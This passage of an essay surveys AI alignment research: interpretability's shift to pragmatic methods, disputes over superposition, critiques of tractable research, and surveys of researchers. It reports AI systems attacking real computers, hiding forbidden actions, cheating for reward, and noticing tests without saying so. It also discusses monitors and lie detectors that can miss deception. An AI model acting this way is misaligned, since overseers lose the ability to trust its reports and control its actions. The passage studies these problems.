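MIRI's leaders think this inference will fail for a superintelligence, because training produces goals nobody intended, and those goals may not show until they matter. Kutasov and colleagues are more hopeful that their methods will keep working as models grow, but they don't claim to have refuted MIRI. "Aligning super intelligent AI models is still an unsolved problem," they write, and their tests cannot rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action in a situation they didn't test.

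### Interpretability gives up its first aim

Much of the appeal of mechanistic interpretability was that researchers who could read a model's values directly would depend less on its behaviour. Olah did more than anyone to make it a field. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the aim that Nelson Elhage and colleagues set out in 2021, to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers", the type of network behind language models. They compared this to recovering readable source code from a finished program, and hoped it might even help people anticipate safety problems in models not yet built.

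Single neurons were hard to interpret because they often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. It converts the first network's list of neuron activations into a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then reconstructs the original list as closely as it can. Ideally, each nonzero entry stands for one concept.

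Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but the team could not say what better scores were useful for. It learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that detectors built from these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal, but a simple steering vector worked just as well for suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested.

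The team then gave up the goal of complete reverse engineering but kept its skills in working with a model's internal state and investigating odd behaviour closely. Each project now needs a task on which researchers can fail, and they try simple methods, such as asking the model, before inventing new ones. The team still allows open-ended exploration for about two weeks at a time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the next day, Nanda said that the work on Sonnet 4.5 had influenced him a good deal. That work had succeeded with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

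The post describes ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several" rather than something everyone should stop doing. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, calls him a founding figure of the field and reports his blunter view that its most ambitious vision is probably dead. Like Nanda, MIRI's leaders had lost faith in an agenda they helped to create, but Nanda found his researchers other work inside the same team.

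Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. It had mainly tried to decompose networks into parts that people could understand and to explain how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey wrote that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult to reach, but he mainly stressed that Anthropic urgently needed partial ones.

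One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to supervise them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its explanation may be false.

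Lindsey's team still studies internal states, but now often at a coarser level than single components. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of a model. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into an English description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from it. Training rewards accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about the original state. The researchers used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

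However, this training does not reward the description for being true. The researchers checked their main findings by other methods. A forum post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that such tools can invent the thoughts they are supposed to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the state led to which words. Its broader complaint about the pragmatic turn is that interpretability is laborious, and if it has to beat simpler methods on every task, researchers will keep whatever wins and drop work that would have led to understanding. Lindsey accepts part of this criticism and does not think such monitors are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

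### A founder's example under dispute

The old aim may have failed because of a mistake by the founders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was largely a misreading. In 2019 he and Olah found the circuit that introduced the idea, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal among unrelated dog neurons. It was the only example they published and the only one he ever saw. He now thinks that later parts of the network never read the car signal back out of the dog neurons, so it was not hidden there.

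Cammarata thinks most neurons that respond to odd combinations of things developed from a single starting point. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the things it responds to were unrelated.

He retrained the old image model with ordinary improvements to its design. He had once found almost no understandable neurons in its last layer, but after retraining he found that at least 99% were easy to interpret. In a preliminary check of an open language model, about 90% of what he counted as separate neuron responses had one main function, and he did not yet understand 2 to 4%. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

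Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on how strongly a neuron must fire to count and on how one job is defined. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that stands to benefit from encouraging results. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, offer some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that single neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods. Single neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

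If Cammarata is right, one striking example from two respected researchers helped lead a field to spend several years untangling networks that were not very tangled. That would be a clear founder effect. It would also mean that, in the pragmatic turn, two leading teams abandoned reverse engineering just as it was becoming easier. The turn could still be sensible, because knowing the job of every neuron is a long way from knowing why a model decided to deceive someone.

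Not all other researchers had followed DeepMind. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on the older approach, while Shallow Review (2025) puts the pragmatic approach at 30 to 60. Hendrycks had attributed much of the enthusiasm for interpretability to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Anthropic's change of course tests his claim. If he is right, many of the people working on the older approach should now move too.

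### Easier questions or testable ones

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on theory, thinks most of the field is working on the wrong problems. In "The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem" (2024), he compared alignment researchers to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that researchers try the hard part of the problem, get nowhere and switch to problems where they can make visible progress. They then attract money and recruits, whether or not their work would help with a superintelligence.

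Researchers could drift toward tractable questions without anybody being foolish or dishonest. Suppose that 80 of 100 newcomers choose tractable questions and 20 choose the hard one. Each year, 80% of those on tractable questions and 40% of those on the hard one get enough results to keep their funding. After three years, about 41 people still work on the tractable questions and one person works on the hard question. Its share has fallen from 20% to 3%, though nobody has learned anything about which question matters more.

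Employers can have the same effect. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. Moving safety research into companies may therefore have changed which questions researchers studied, for reasons unrelated to evidence.

The usual reply is that researchers can now directly study problems that were once out of reach. Nanda's team points out that today's models show hints of scheming, recognise tests and cheat for reward, which earlier models did not. In 2004 a researcher who wanted to study an AI that faked good behaviour had to imagine one. Two interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) thought the field should concentrate on AI like today's language models even if something else turned out to be more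 likely. One reason to do so is that an immediate danger can deserve attention before a more common one.

DeepMind's researchers also concede part of Wentworth's point. They warn that a lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception. They recommend continually checking whether the test still tracks the real goal. This is good advice, but somebody has to judge when it no longer does, and MIRI had the same difficulty judging progress in its mathematics.

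Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, show how much progress is now possible on safety problems that can be measured. They had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery, and scored the results on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

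Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because success was easy to measure. They contrast these failures with harder problems, such as supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisor and getting it to report what it knows, both of which Christiano worked on. If agents take over the measurable work, companies could free their people for the hard problems, or they could produce much more of the measurable work.

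Wentworth seems right that the field drifts towards questions with quick results, and the drift alone is not evidence that those questions are better. But he is too harsh if he means that the new work is irrelevant to the old problem. Training a model on the reasons for good conduct changes its behaviour in situations it has not seen, which training on good conduct alone often fails to do. Yudkowsky's original approach could hardly have produced this finding, which required a model to train. It still falls well short of what he wanted, because nobody yet knows whether it holds for a mind that its trainers cannot understand.

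### What researchers still take from the founders

McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The founders' account of how a catastrophe might happen, in which misaligned AI takes over, was still the most common one. Seven experts accepted it to some degree and two explicitly disagreed. The founders' method, theoretical argument, had much less support. The experts were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, tests of models' behaviour, and governance. When asked about the field's mistakes, they commonly said it had relied too much on theoretical argument and been too insular.

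Many participants also criticised MIRI, and nobody from MIRI took part because none of the staff McLean approached was available. McLean chose people partly for their range of opinions and partly because they were easy to reach, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field.

By February 2026, even the focus on misaligned AI taking over by itself, the founders' original fear, was less secure. In a survey before a summit of leaders and thinkers on existential risk, the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Forty-three of them wanted the community to put more or much more effort into the danger of people using AI to seize power, but the group leaned slightly towards less effort on misaligned AI taking over by itself. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 wanted more work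 on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later wanted less.

They may still have believed in the danger the founders warned about, since the survey asked about additional effort and misaligned AI already gets a great deal. Critics also pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views and circulated memos urging more attention to human takeover. One critic guessed that the invited circle represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees had themselves voted up many of the memos, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them. The choice of invitees matters for measuring influence, because a survey of a founder's successors will find more agreement with the founder than a survey of everyone who studies AI.

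### Influence outside research

Each attendee could name up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, appeals to companies, and US-China relations ranked highest. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research two years earlier. The leaders at the summit may have reached a similar conclusion for other reasons, since few of them can have shared MIRI's near-certainty of disaster when their median estimate of its probability was 25%. Still, the similarity suggests that MIRI's founders now agree with the field's leaders more about what to do than about what to research.

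Yudkowsky and Soares have an audience among politicians and the public that agent foundations never had. Readers of their 2025 book did not need to accept their mathematics or know that most alignment researchers had stopped using it. The surveys of researchers cannot measure this influence, and it is hard to separate from the effect of real incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

The public also hears the founders' warnings from people who draw the opposite conclusion. Transformer describes company leaders who warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic and give that danger as their reason to build it first.
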